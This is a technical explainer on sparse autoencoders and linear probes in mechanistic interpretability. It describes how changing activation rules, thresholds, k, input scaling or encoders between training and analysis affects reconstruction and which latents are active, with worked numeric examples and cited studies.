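# Sparse autoencoders and probes that run differently at analysis time than in training

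## What sparse autoencoders and probes compute, and what can change after training

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts they can name. A probe is a simpler tool, a classifier that takes the same activity and detects one property chosen in advance, such as whether a text is in French. Both are standard in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally. Researchers often run these tools differently after training. They may pick the active units by a different rule, move a cut-off, or feed in numbers on a different scale. How much such a change matters depends on the calculations the tool performs.

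### Activation vectors and the dictionary

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector x. This vector has 768 entries in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that many interpretability studies use. Individual entries are hard to interpret because each one usually responds to several unrelated things. The common explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features than the vector has entries, so features have to share entries.

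Most SAE work assumes that each feature has its own direction in activation space, and that x is roughly a weighted sum of the directions of the features present. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of the token "Canada", whose vector might be a sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C", "noun" and a few more. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists several counterexamples to this assumption and treats it as an approximation that holds in some settings. An SAE returns a decomposition whether or not the assumption holds.

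The computation has two halves. The encoder turns the activation vector into a much longer list of scores and then sets most of them to zero:

z = W_enc x + b_enc

f = σ(z)

The decoder adds up what remains:

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each entry of these longer lists belongs to one latent. The number z_i is the latent's raw score, or pre-activation, which is the dot product of x with row i of the matrix W_enc, plus a constant bias. The function σ is the activation rule, and f_i is the score after the rule is applied. Column i of W_dec is the latent's direction in the dictionary, and x̂ is the rebuilt activation vector. Some papers subtract b_dec from x before encoding. This is equivalent to using a different encoder bias, since W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc equals W_enc x + (b_enc − W_enc b_dec).

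The dictionary is far larger than the vector it describes. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, used an SAE with about half a million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4o, with 64 active per token. A latent is a unit of the SAE, and a feature is the property that someone takes the latent to stand for, so the number of latents is not evidence that there are as many features.

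Only a few latents should be active because a dictionary with more directions than dimensions can reconstruct the same vector in many ways. Take a two-dimensional space and a dictionary of three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The vector (0.6, 0.8) equals the third direction, but it also equals 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second, as well as infinitely many mixtures of all three. Accurate reconstruction alone cannot determine which combination to use, but a preference for few active latents selects the third direction by itself. This preference also matches the guess that only a few of the many things the model can represent are relevant to any one token.

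Training therefore has two aims, a small squared distance ‖x − x̂‖² and a small number of active latents. Most SAE designs differ in the activation rule they use for the second aim.

### Four activation rules

ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU each either leave a latent's pre-activation unchanged or set it to zero. If the trained weights stay fixed, switching from one of these rules to another can therefore change only which latents are set to zero.

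| Rule | f_i = z_i if the condition holds, otherwise 0 | The latent's state depends on |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | z_i > 0 | neither other latents nor other tokens |
| TopK | z_i is among the k highest scores on this token | the other latents on the same token |
| BatchTopK | z_i is among the n × k highest scores in a batch of n tokens | the other latents and the other tokens |
| JumpReLU | z_i > θ_i | neither other latents nor other tokens |

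ReLU is the oldest of the four in this line of work. It does little to keep the number of active latents down, so its users add a penalty to the training loss, λ times the sum of the latents' values. Training can reduce this penalty by shrinking every value, including those of latents that ought to be active. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes the underlying difficulty, which is that a latent's score tends to be high when its feature is present, and low but not always negative when the feature is absent. ReLU lets the low positive scores through. Lowering the bias removes them, but it also reduces every genuine activation by the same amount.

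JumpReLU deals with this by setting scores below a threshold θ to zero and leaving scores above it unchanged. Rajamanoharan and colleagues give each latent its own threshold and learn the thresholds along with the weights, while others apply one threshold to the whole dictionary.

TopK drops the sparsity penalty and fixes the number of active latents per token, however much information the token carries. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, scaled this rule up to a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, let the number vary between tokens by ranking all the scores in a batch together, and some tokens used a single latent while others used more than 80.

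A small example shows the rules at work. Suppose an SAE has four latents, A to D, and three tokens produce these pre-activations:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 | −0.5 |
| Token 2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| Token 3 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.1 |

ReLU keeps A, B and C on both token 1 and token 2. TopK with k = 2 keeps A and B on both. JumpReLU with a shared threshold of 1.0 keeps A, B and C on token 1 and nothing on token 2. With BatchTopK, the features kept on a token depend on the other tokens in the batch. If tokens 1 and 2 form a batch and k = 2, the four highest scores are 3.0, 2.0, 1.2 and 0.9, so token 1 keeps A, B and C while token 2 keeps only A. If token 1 is batched with token 3 instead, the four highest scores are 3.0, 2.5, 2.2 and 2.0, so token 1 loses C even though its text and C's score of 1.2 are unchanged.

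TopK has a milder form of the same dependence. Latent C is off on token 1 because A and B outrank it. If B's score drops from 2.0 to 1.0, C turns on, again with its own score unchanged. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish ReLU and JumpReLU, which treat each latent separately, from TopK, which couples them. This coupling complicates claims such as "this latent fires when the text mentions Canada", because whether the latent fires depends partly on what else the text mentions.

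### L0, reconstruction error and downstream loss

L0 is the number of latents active on a token, and papers usually report its average over many tokens. In the example, TopK gives an L0 of 2 on each of tokens 1 and 2. BatchTopK gives 3 on token 1 and 1 on token 2, so the average is still 2.

Reconstruction error is the squared distance ‖x − x̂‖² between an activation vector x and the SAE's reconstruction x̂. Since activation vectors differ in size between models and layers, Gao and colleagues divide the average error by the error from always predicting the mean activation vector. A normalized error of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means the SAE does no better than predicting the mean.

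Squared distance weights every direction in the vector equally, though the language model may depend heavily on some and hardly at all on others. Downstream loss measures the effect on the model directly. The researcher replaces x with x̂ partway through the model's computation, runs the remaining layers, and measures how well the model still predicts the next token. Researchers usually report the increase in prediction loss (cross-entropy) over the unmodified model.

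When researchers train a series of SAEs at different sparsity levels, the SAEs with higher L0 tend to have lower squared error and a smaller loss increase. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports results for JumpReLU SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. For the smallest dictionary, an average L0 of 19 came with a squared error of 3.34 and a loss increase of 0.579. At an L0 of 155, the error was 1.34 and the loss increase was 0.116. Each result comes from a separate SAE with weights fitted to its own sparsity level, so the results don't predict what happens when someone changes the L0 of a trained SAE.

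Two of these measures can make an SAE look better than it is. Some papers report downstream loss as a percentage recovered, where 0% is the loss after setting the activation vector to zero. Zeroing the vector damages the model's predictions so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. The 16-million-latent SAE of Gao and colleagues scores 98.2% on this scale, yet GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place predicts text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

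Lower reconstruction error at a given L0 is poor evidence that an SAE's latents are the right ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built artificial data from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average, and trained an SAE that could use only 5 latents per input. Its error was 2.73, while a dictionary of the true features under the same limit had an error of 4.88. The trained SAE reached its lower error by blending features that tend to occur together, so its latents did not match the true ones. This matters whenever someone defends a change of rule by pointing to the error alone.

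### The linear probe

A probe needs labels, which an SAE does not. The researcher collects texts with and without some property, records the model's activation vectors, and fits a weight vector w and a constant b so that the score

s = w · x + b

comes out high when the property is present and low when it is absent. The sigmoid function then squeezes the score into a number between 0 and 1, and the probe reports the property if that number exceeds a decision threshold τ.

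A probe scores each token, so classifying a whole text also requires an aggregation rule to combine the token scores. The simplest rule is to average them. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) do this in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* for their baseline linear probe, which is trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They fit the weights on one set of texts and choose the threshold τ on another to minimize a weighted mix of false alarms and misses.

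A linear probe's score, like a latent's pre-activation, is a dot product plus a constant, and comparing the score with τ resembles the JumpReLU test. Both tools are therefore open to the same kinds of change. The labels determine what a probe is meant to detect, whereas someone has to work out after training what a latent responds to. Neither tool shows that the model uses the property. Shi and colleagues point out that a linear probe can read many properties even from networks with random weights.

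### What can differ between training and analysis

Some machine learning methods deliberately run differently in training and at test time. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012) introduced dropout, which omits a random half of the hidden units during training and uses all of them at test time with their outgoing weights halved. *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) introduced the method of that name, which rescales values by the statistics of the current batch during training and by fixed statistics afterwards. A difference is therefore not in itself an error, but both methods include a step that compensates for the change, and it is fair to ask for an equivalent step in an SAE or a probe.

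The most visible change is to the selection rule. Tillman and Mossing trained their SAE with TopK, then replaced it with JumpReLU, using one threshold for all latents, so that they could compute each latent independently. They set the threshold so that 64 latents were still active on an average token. Matching the average this way can still change which latents are active on individual tokens. For tokens 1 and 2 above, any threshold between 0.4 and 0.9 keeps the average L0 at 2 but turns C on for token 1 and B off for token 2.

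SAEs trained with BatchTopK routinely go through a similar switch, so that a latent's state doesn't depend on which texts share its batch. Bussmann and colleagues replace the ranking with a fixed threshold after training. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does the same and describes the thresholded form as equivalent, but the two forms cannot be exactly equivalent in the example. The cut-off lies between 0.4 and 0.9 for the batch of tokens 1 and 2, and between 1.5 and 2.0 for the batch of tokens 1 and 3, so no single threshold fits both batches. With probes, the aggregation rule can change. Some of the probes that Kramár and colleagues test combine token scores one way during training and another way when they are run.

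The threshold's value can also change while the rule stays the same. On tokens 1 and 2, raising a shared JumpReLU threshold from 0.5 to 1.0 switches off A on token 2 and lowers the average L0 from 2 to 1.5. Running a TopK SAE with a different k is a similar change. Adjusting the threshold is routine with probes. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which uses probes to detect errors in a model's reasoning, sets a "loose" threshold at 0.7 times a calibrated one so that the probe fires more readily. Changing τ leaves the probe's scores unchanged and affects only which ones count as a yes. Changing θ in an SAE also changes the reconstruction, because a latent that falls below θ drops out of the sum.

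The change that is easiest to miss concerns the scale of the input. Many training pipelines multiply activation vectors by a scaling factor S before the SAE receives them. Writing w_i for row i of W_enc and b_i for the latent's bias, the score becomes

z_i = S (w_i · x) + b_i

and it exceeds θ when w_i · x > (θ − b_i) / S. Suppose training used S = 0.5, with a bias of −0.5 and a threshold of 1.0. The latent then needs a dot product above 3 to be active. If an analyst forgets the scaling and feeds in raw activations, 1.5 is enough. The weights and the stated threshold are exactly as published, and the latent fires on tokens where it used to be silent.

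The scaling factor can differ from one token to the next. Gao and colleagues subtract the mean of each vector's entries and then scale the vector to length 1. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026), which applies SAEs to a model of patients' disease histories, also normalizes each vector before encoding, so converting a reconstruction back to the model's own units requires the original scale of that input. Probes have a similar requirement. The probe in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* standardizes its inputs with means and standard deviations from the training data, and its weights make sense only with those numbers.

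Some activation rules are more sensitive to input scale than others. In a TopK SAE without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies every latent's score by that number, so the ranking does not change and the reconstruction scales by the same factor. Biases do not scale with the input, so in an SAE that has them, a latent with a large bias can enter or leave the top k when the input is rescaled.

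## TopK autoencoders run with a different k or with a threshold

The TopK rule and the practice of changing it after training both predate their use on language models. Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, trained on small images with k active latents, then kept αk after training, with α at least 1, because this slightly improved the performance of a classifier using the latents.

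### Encoding with αk latents

Makhzani and Frey trained the autoencoder at k, without labels. They then froze its weights, kept the αk highest scores for each image, and fitted a logistic regression to them. They chose α on held-out validation images. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the best setting was k = 25 and α = 3 (75 of 1,000 latents active), with an error rate of 1.35%. On NORB, a set of images of toys in five categories, it was k = 150 and α = 2 (300 of 4,000 latents active), with an error rate of 8.6%. Logistic regression on the raw pixels had error rates of 7.2% and 23%, respectively. Makhzani and Frey describe the gain from α only as "slightly better performance" and don't list error rates for α = 1.

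Makhzani and Frey's reason is that learning a dictionary and encoding with it are separate tasks. They cite Coates and Ng, who found that the best encoding for a classifier often differs from the one used to train the dictionary. They compare this with k-means clustering, which assigns each data point to exactly one cluster while learning the cluster centres. A classifier does better with soft assignments, which record how close a point is to several centres.

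The value of k in training also shapes the dictionary. On MNIST, Makhzani and Frey's latents learned small local fragments at k = 100, longer strokes at k = 40, and patterns too global to divide a digit into parts at k = 10. An autoencoder trained at k = 25 and run at k = 75 therefore uses as many latents per image as one trained at k = 75, but its latents are the longer strokes that a low k produces.

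This result carries over only partly to SAEs. Makhzani and Frey fitted their classifier to the αk codes, so it could adapt to the extra latents. If two latents respond to the same stroke, logistic regression can give each a smaller weight. An SAE's decoder can't adjust in this way, because its weights are fixed after training at k.

Gao and colleagues drop the activation rule entirely in one of their quality tests. For each of 61 labelled properties, such as sentiment or the language of a text, they fit a small logistic classifier to each latent's pre-activation and select the single latent that best predicts the label. A latent can score well even if TopK would have set it to zero on many of the relevant tokens. A good score therefore shows that the encoder computed a value that predicts the property, but not that the latent was active when the property was present.

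### Changing k and keeping the decoder

Gao and colleagues also replaced the activation rule in trained SAEs with TopK at many new values, k', and recorded the average reconstruction error for each. They wanted to know whether an SAE gives a progressive code, a data compression term for a code whose first part yields a rough version of the signal and whose later parts refine it. For an SAE, this means that the error keeps falling as latents are added in order of their scores.

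SAEs trained with TopK had this property only up to about the training k. Reconstruction error kept falling for k' slightly above k, then rose substantially as k' increased further. Gao and colleagues interpret this as a kind of overfitting to k. They credit Makhzani and Frey with the same observation about values slightly above k, but their 
paper reports classification results, not reconstruction error.

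Changing k after training affected downstream loss less than it affected reconstruction error. Among SAEs of different sizes trained at the same sparsity, Gao and colleagues found that downstream loss followed a power law in the reconstruction error. They name changing k after training as a case where this relationship does not hold, so anyone who changes k has to measure both.

A short calculation shows how an extra latent can do harm. Let r be the part of x that the reconstruction still misses, and suppose the next latent has value f and a decoder direction d of length 1. Adding it changes the squared error by

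‖r − f d‖² − ‖r‖² = f² − 2f (d · r)

so the error falls only if d · r is greater than f/2. In other words, the latent's direction has to match what is still missing, and its value must not be too large for the amount missing. During training, the reconstruction loss adjusts only the k latents that TopK selects on a token. Nothing in that loss teaches the next latent in line to have a value that suits the remainder.

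The two-dimensional dictionary from the previous section has directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If the encoder uses the same directions and has no biases, the input (0.6, 0.8) gives the three latents scores of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0.

| k' | Latents kept | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | third | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 |
| 2 | third and second | (0.6, 1.6) | 0.64 |
| 3 | all | (1.2, 1.6) | 1.00 |

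The third latent alone reconstructs the input perfectly. The second has a high score only because its direction overlaps with the third's, so adding it counts the same part of the input twice. If the two directions were orthogonal, adding the second latent would not cause this error.

Lowering k makes some latents fire much less often. In *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability and Accuracy*, Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and ran them at many values of k. They counted latents as "almost dead" if they fired less than once in 100,000 tokens. An SAE trained at k = 128 had more almost dead latents when run at 64 or 32. A latent that usually ranks between 33rd and 128th when it fires will rarely fire at k = 32, although its weights and scores haven't changed. Researchers who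 report how many latents are dead, or how rarely a latent fires, should therefore state the k at which they ran the SAE.

Balagansky and colleagues describe ordinary TopK SAEs as performing poorly at values below the training k, whereas Gao and colleagues report a progressive code there. The two findings are compatible, because error can fall steadily as k' rises towards k and still be higher, at each lower value, than the error of an SAE trained for that value. A progressive code is enough for a rough reconstruction from a few latents, but someone who wants the best sparse SAE at k' = 32 should compare with one trained at 32.

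### Training for several values of k

If an SAE overfits to one k, the natural remedy is to train it on more than one. Gao and colleagues call their version Multi-TopK. For each token they compute the reconstruction twice, once from the k highest latents and once from the 4k highest, and minimize

L(k) + L(4k)/8

where L(k) is the reconstruction error with k latents. With k = 32, for example, the second term uses 128 latents and has one eighth of the weight. This was enough to give a progressive code over all the values of k' they tested. The cost is a slightly higher error at k itself than plain TopK training gives.

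Balagansky and colleagues extended the idea to every k up to a maximum K. Their HierarchicalTopK loss is the average of L(1), L(2), ..., L(K). It adds little computation, since each reconstruction is the previous one plus one more latent. A single SAE trained this way with K = 128 matched or beat separate TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained at 32, 64 and 128, at all sparsity levels up to 128. It also kept more latents alive when k was lowered.

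They then checked how many terms the average needs. Using k = 1 and every multiple of 8 worked as well as using every value. Using only 1, 64 and 128 gave much worse results below 128, though better ones above it. So training at a few widely spaced values doesn't guarantee good results between them. Two terms were enough for Gao and colleagues, but they used different models and had a different aim, which was to stop the error from rising when more than k latents are active.

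Both methods narrow the difference between training and analysis by training the SAE across the settings an analyst might choose. An analyst who downloads a finished TopK SAE can't use either method, and can safely run the SAE only at its training k or values close to it.

### Replacing TopK with a threshold

In the same experiment, Gao and colleagues also ran the trained SAEs with JumpReLU in place of TopK, using one fixed threshold θ for all latents. They varied θ to get different average values of L0 and compared the resulting errors with those of TopK at the same L0.

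The result depended on how the SAE had been trained. For plain TopK training, the two curves coincided at sparsity levels below the training k, but above it the threshold gave a higher error than TopK. For Multi-TopK, the curves nearly coincided at all sparsity levels, so the SAE could run with either a fixed or a varying number of latents without worse reconstruction. The curves also coincided for SAEs trained with ReLU and a sparsity penalty.

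Gao and colleagues don't explain why the curves diverge, but the variation in L0 may be why. A threshold that keeps 50 latents on average may keep 20 on one token and 80 on another. If the SAE was trained at k = 50, the second token has 30 latents that would have been dropped in training, and their values may not work well with the other 50. When the average is well below the training k, few tokens have more than k active latents, and those latents are mostly ones that were used together in training. Multi-TopK also trains the extra latents, and the gap closes.

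Balagansky and colleagues tested the case that matters most in practice, where a threshold keeps the average L0 equal to the training k. They trained SAEs with 64 active latents and evaluated each with TopK and with a threshold that kept 64 active on average. For the TopK SAE, switching to the threshold lowered the explained variance, which is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures, from 0.8577 to 0.8511. They judge the difference insignificant. The unexplained share rose by about 5%, from 0.1423 to 0.1489. The explained variance of their hierarchical SAE was almost unchanged.

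Gao and colleagues found that it is sometimes better to train a ReLU SAE with a weak sparsity penalty and apply TopK or a threshold afterwards than to train it with a penalty strong enough to reach the same L0. This may be because the penalty shrinks latent values. If a latent should have the value a, minimizing (a − f)² + λf gives f = a − λ/2, so for a = 2 the value is 1.8 with λ = 0.4 and 1.6 with λ = 0.8. Setting weak latents to zero after training lowers L0 without shrinking the strong ones further.

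### Llama Scope's case for a threshold

The best-documented release of TopK SAEs with a threshold is the work of He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*. They trained 256 SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta. The set covers four positions in each of the model's 32 layers, with about 32,000 or 128,000 latents per SAE. All of them were trained with k = 50. After training, He and colleagues replaced TopK with a single threshold, set so that 50 latents are active on average over the training distribution. (They also rescaled the weights so that the SAE accepts the model's own activations.)

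He and colleagues find TopK convenient in training because the researcher can set L0 directly and watch the error fall. They prefer a threshold for analysis because it treats each latent independently, so no latent stays inactive "merely because other features are more strongly activated".

A TopK autoencoder keeps only the k largest latents on each token, so a latent can be off just because others were larger. This is why latent C was off on token 1 in the earlier four-latent example. If A, B and C stand for unrelated properties, we can't tell from C being off whether its property is present.

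When latents overlap, however, the competition between them can provide information that a single latent's score does not. With the earlier dictionary of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the second latent scores 0.8 on both the input (0.6, 0.8) and the input (0, 0.8). It is redundant on the first input, because the third latent accounts for the whole input. It is the correct latent for the second input, where the third latent scores only 0.64. TopK with k = 1 picks the correct latent both times. A threshold on the second latent's score gives the same result for both inputs, so it is wrong on one of them.

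An encoder with different weights could separate these two inputs, but that remedy has limits. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, study the problem under the name "explaining away". Wet grass could be due to rain or to a sprinkler. A wet roof is evidence for rain, and because rain would explain the wet grass, the sprinkler becomes less likely, even though the grass is just as wet. They use a simple model in which each feature is either on or off and noise is added to the sum of the feature directions. They prove that if a feature's direction overlaps with another's without being parallel to it, no function of a single weighted sum of the input equals the feature's exact probability on every input.

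This proof covers ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, as well as BatchTopK SAEs with a fixed threshold. Vafaii and colleagues note that it doesn't cover TopK SAEs, because whether a latent fires can depend on every other latent's score. Converting a TopK SAE to use a threshold therefore makes the proven limit apply to it. TopK may still handle overlap poorly, because it compares scores without regard to which directions overlap. A strong latent can keep a weak one from firing whether the two are redundant or unrelated.

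The conversion also allows combinations of latents that the SAE didn't have to use together in training. If 80 latents exceed the threshold on a token, training adjusted the 50 strongest to sum to the activation vector, and analysis now adds the other 30. Larger combinations did occur early in training, because He et al. gradually lowered the number of active latents from 4,096, the size of the model's activation vector, to 50 over the first 10% of training. But the weights then had the remaining 90% to adjust to using 50.

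Llama Scope doesn't compare its SAEs under the two rules in its main results, so how much the change degrades them is unknown. If the 5% rise that Balagansky and colleagues found on Gemma is typical, average reconstruction error increases only modestly. The 5% figure is less informative about individual latents, which can switch on or off on particular tokens even when the average L0 is matched.

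### Llama Scope on longer texts and a fine-tuned model

He and colleagues tested the SAEs on material unlike their training data, but their text is ambiguous about which rule selected the latents, and that affects how to read the results. They write that they evaluated all SAEs after the post-training processing, which suggests the threshold, but their definition of the reconstruction in the evaluation refers to the equation for TopK. The best evidence is that the average L0 rose from 50 to 55 on long texts. Strict TopK with k = 50 can't keep more than 50 latents on any token, so at least that test must have used a threshold or some other rule that lets the number vary.

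Training used sequences of up to 1,024 tokens. For the test, He and colleagues took 166 documents longer than 8,192 tokens and cut each to 8,192, about 1.3 million tokens in all. Performance declined with position in the text and levelled off towards the end. In the last 1,024 tokens, the average reconstruction error was 0.0086, 12% higher than on the training data.

The rise in L0 is part of the result, because a threshold set on one kind of text may keep a different number of latents on another. Here it kept 10% more. TopK would have held L0 at 50, so the whole effect of the longer context would have appeared in the error. With the threshold, the 12% increase compares 55 latents with 50. Without a run at a fixed number of latents, we can't tell how much of the increase comes from unfamiliar activations and how much from the additional latents.

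The second test used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a version of the model fine-tuned to follow instructions. He and colleagues ran it on about 4,000 chat histories and applied 64 of the SAEs, one of each width at the output of every layer. They found no significant rise in L0 or in the damage to the model's predictions, except in the two SAEs at the last layer. At layer 15, inserting the wider SAE's reconstruction raised the prediction loss by 0.162 in the original model and 0.090 in the fine-tuned one, at the same L0.

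L0 can change under a threshold, so a stable L0 is some evidence that the cut-off transfers, since about as many scores exceed θ in the fine-tuned model as in the original. Under TopK, L0 would be stable by construction. He and colleagues attribute the lower loss increase to the chat tasks being less sensitive to SAE errors. It isn't evidence that the SAEs suit the fine-tuned model better, and they don't claim that it is. Neither test examines whether the latents still represent the same features.

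### Solving again for the latent values

The changes so far affect which latents are active, but each active latent keeps the value the encoder gave it. In a second experiment, Gao and colleagues kept the trained dictionary and computed new values for each input. They ran the encoder, froze the set of active latents, and adjusted the values of those latents to minimize the reconstruction error without letting any value become negative.

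In ReLU SAEs the new values were higher on average, which fits the shrinkage caused by the sparsity penalty. In TopK SAEs, which have no such penalty, the values changed less and did not tend to rise. The procedure noticeably improved reconstruction error and downstream loss in both kinds of SAE. It closed only part of the gap between ReLU and TopK SAEs, so the rest of TopK's advantage must come from the dictionary or from the choice of active latents.

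Refinement can also remove the error added when k' is too high. For the input (0.6, 0.8), TopK with k' = 2 kept the second and third latents at values of 0.8 and 1.0, and the error was 0.64. If we solve for the best values of the same two latents, the second gets 0 and the third gets 1.0, and the error returns to 0. In general, adding a latent can't raise the error if all the values are solved for again, because the new latent can be given the value 0. The rise in error that Gao and colleagues saw above k therefore comes from using values that aren't the best ones in combination, not from the larger set of latents.

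The idea is older than SAEs. Makhzani and Frey present their training method as an approximation to an algorithm called iterative thresholding with inversion. The algorithm picks the k highest scores, and then computes the best values for the chosen latents by least squares:

f_Γ = (W_Γᵀ W_Γ)⁻¹ W_Γᵀ x

Here Γ is the chosen set and W_Γ contains the dictionary directions of its members. The iterative method then uses the remaining error to revise the set, and repeats. A TopK encoder makes only the first selection and uses its scores as the values, so training has to make those scores good enough for that purpose.

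Makhzani and Frey prove a condition under which that first selection is already right. Suppose x is an exact sum of k dictionary directions of length 1, with values from z_1, the largest, down to z_k, the smallest. Let μ be the largest absolute dot product between any two directions in the dictionary. If

kμ ≤ z_k / (2z_1)

then the k highest scores belong to the correct latents. The condition is demanding. With k = 50 and all values equal, μ can be at most 0.01. When He and colleagues placed about 32,000 random directions in a space of Llama's 4,096 dimensions, the largest dot product was 0.09. Because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, a TopK encoder may still choose well when it fails, but at this scale the theorem gives no assurance.

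### Replacing the encoder altogether

Inference-time optimization drops the encoder's choice of latents too. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, credit its use with SAEs to a 2024 progress update by Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind. The method keeps the decoder and, for each activation vector, searches for a sparse set of values that reconstructs it well. In O'Neill and colleagues' version, the search minimizes

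‖x − W_dec f‖² + λ Σ |f_i|

over f. A greedy alternative, matching pursuit, picks the direction that best fits what remains of x, subtracts its contribution, and repeats. For the input (0.6, 0.8) it picks the third direction, finds nothing left over, and stops.

Statisticians call an encoder "amortized" because training does the computation for the search once, and each new input then needs only one quick pass. The drawback is the amortization gap, which for one input is the difference between the loss with the encoder's values and the lowest loss that any allowed values could reach with the same dictionary. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) defines the gap for a whole dataset as the average over its inputs. This average is zero only if the encoder returns an optimal set of values for every input.

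O'Neill and colleagues prove that a standard encoder, made of one linear map and a nonlinearity, must have a gap above zero. Their theorem assumes N features, at most K of them active at once with K at least 2, and a layer of M dimensions, where M is smaller than N but large enough that a search could recover the features. The linear map computes all N scores from the same M numbers, so the scores can't vary independently, and the nonlinearity can't correct for that.

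How much the search helps depends on the dictionary. O'Neill and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions and 3 features active at a time, measuring how well the recovered values correlated with the true ones. When they supplied the true dictionary, inference-time optimization recovered the values better than either a standard SAE encoder or one with an extra hidden layer. When each method had to learn its own dictionary, inference-time optimization did about as well as the standard encoder. Classical sparse coding, which also runs the search during training, scored more than 10% higher than both. O'Neill and colleagues caution that they didn't use matching pursuit and may have underestimated inference-time optimization.

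*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion in controlled experiments. Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept the SAE's dictionary but replaced its encoder with FISTA, a standard iterative solver. The SAE still recovered the true features poorly because its dictionary directions were substantially wrong, and a better solver can't recover a feature that has no direction in the dictionary. When they supplied a good dictionary, the same problem was solvable at every scale they tried.

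Results on language models are mixed. *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders* (Sun, Wang and Hu, 2026) compared encoders with iterative search on trained SAEs. According to Vafaii and colleagues' summary, extra search steps lowered the reconstruction error of BatchTopK SAEs but hardly changed how well the latents predicted labelled properties. For TopK SAEs on Gemma, replacing the encoder entirely worsened feature splitting, meaning that one feature was spread over more latents. On Pythia-160M, a small open model, search made latents more selective for the properties tested and generally improved the results of interventions on the model. Anyone who re-solves for the latent values of a published SAE should therefore expect lower error, but test separately whether the latents have become more useful.

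### Ten steps at evaluation

Vafaii and colleagues' method, BeFOND, uses iterative search instead of an encoder, both to learn its dictionary and at analysis time. Each latent has a probability of being on. At every step, the method raises the probabilities of latents that fit the input and lowers those of latents whose evidence other latents already account for. A threshold removes this competition between latents, but BeFOND keeps it, with a strength that depends on how much their directions overlap.

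The number of steps still differs between training and analysis. For the SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, Vafaii and colleagues drew the number at random during training, with a mean of 16 and a maximum of 100, and used 10 at evaluation for their main results. At evaluation they also kept only latents with a probability above 0.5 and set the others to zero, whereas the equations that update the dictionary use the probabilities themselves. Varying the number of steps should have the same kind of benefit as Multi-TopK, since the dictionary has to work with many different numbers of steps, but they report no comparison on Gemma with training at a fixed number.

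With about 524,000 latents and 50 million training tokens, BeFOND did better than encoder-based SAEs trained on the same data. Its best single latent predicted labelled properties with an average accuracy of 0.789, against 0.774 for the best of those SAEs. On RAVEL, a benchmark that tests whether an intervention changes one attribute of an entity without changing the others, BeFOND scored 0.827 against 0.748. These gains come from both a new dictionary and a new way of using it, so they don't show what ten steps of search would do for an existing SAE. BeFOND also took 12 to 14 times as long to train as a BatchTopK SAE.

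Vafaii and colleagues also varied the number of steps at evaluation from 1 to 40 while keeping the trained dictionary fixed. Accuracy on the labelled properties peaked within the first few steps, while the RAVEL score generally kept improving with more steps. The best number of steps therefore depends on whether the latents are used to detect a property or to change the model's behaviour.

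## BatchTopK: from ranking a batch to one fixed threshold

TopK training uses exactly k latents on every token, so applying a threshold afterwards produces counts of active latents that the SAE never had in training. Bussmann and colleagues designed BatchTopK to let the count vary during training too. This makes a token's active latents depend on the other tokens in its batch, so the method switches to a fixed threshold once training ends. The survey by Barez and colleagues describes this two-stage procedure as the normal way to run BatchTopK.

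### Why BatchTopK ranks a whole batch

Some tokens contain more information to represent than others. A TopK SAE with k = 32 still uses 32 latents on every token, including both the marker that opens a text, before any of the text has been processed, and a word deep inside a technical argument. BatchTopK ranks the scores of all n tokens in a batch together and keeps the n × k highest, so tokens use k latents on average, but each can use more or fewer depending on its content.

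In an idealized case where the decoder directions are orthonormal and each score is the coefficient that minimizes the error along its direction, keeping a latent with score z lowers the squared error by z², whichever token it belongs to. Keeping the nk highest scores in the batch therefore gives the lowest total error for nk latents. TopK does equally well only when exactly k of those scores belong to each token.

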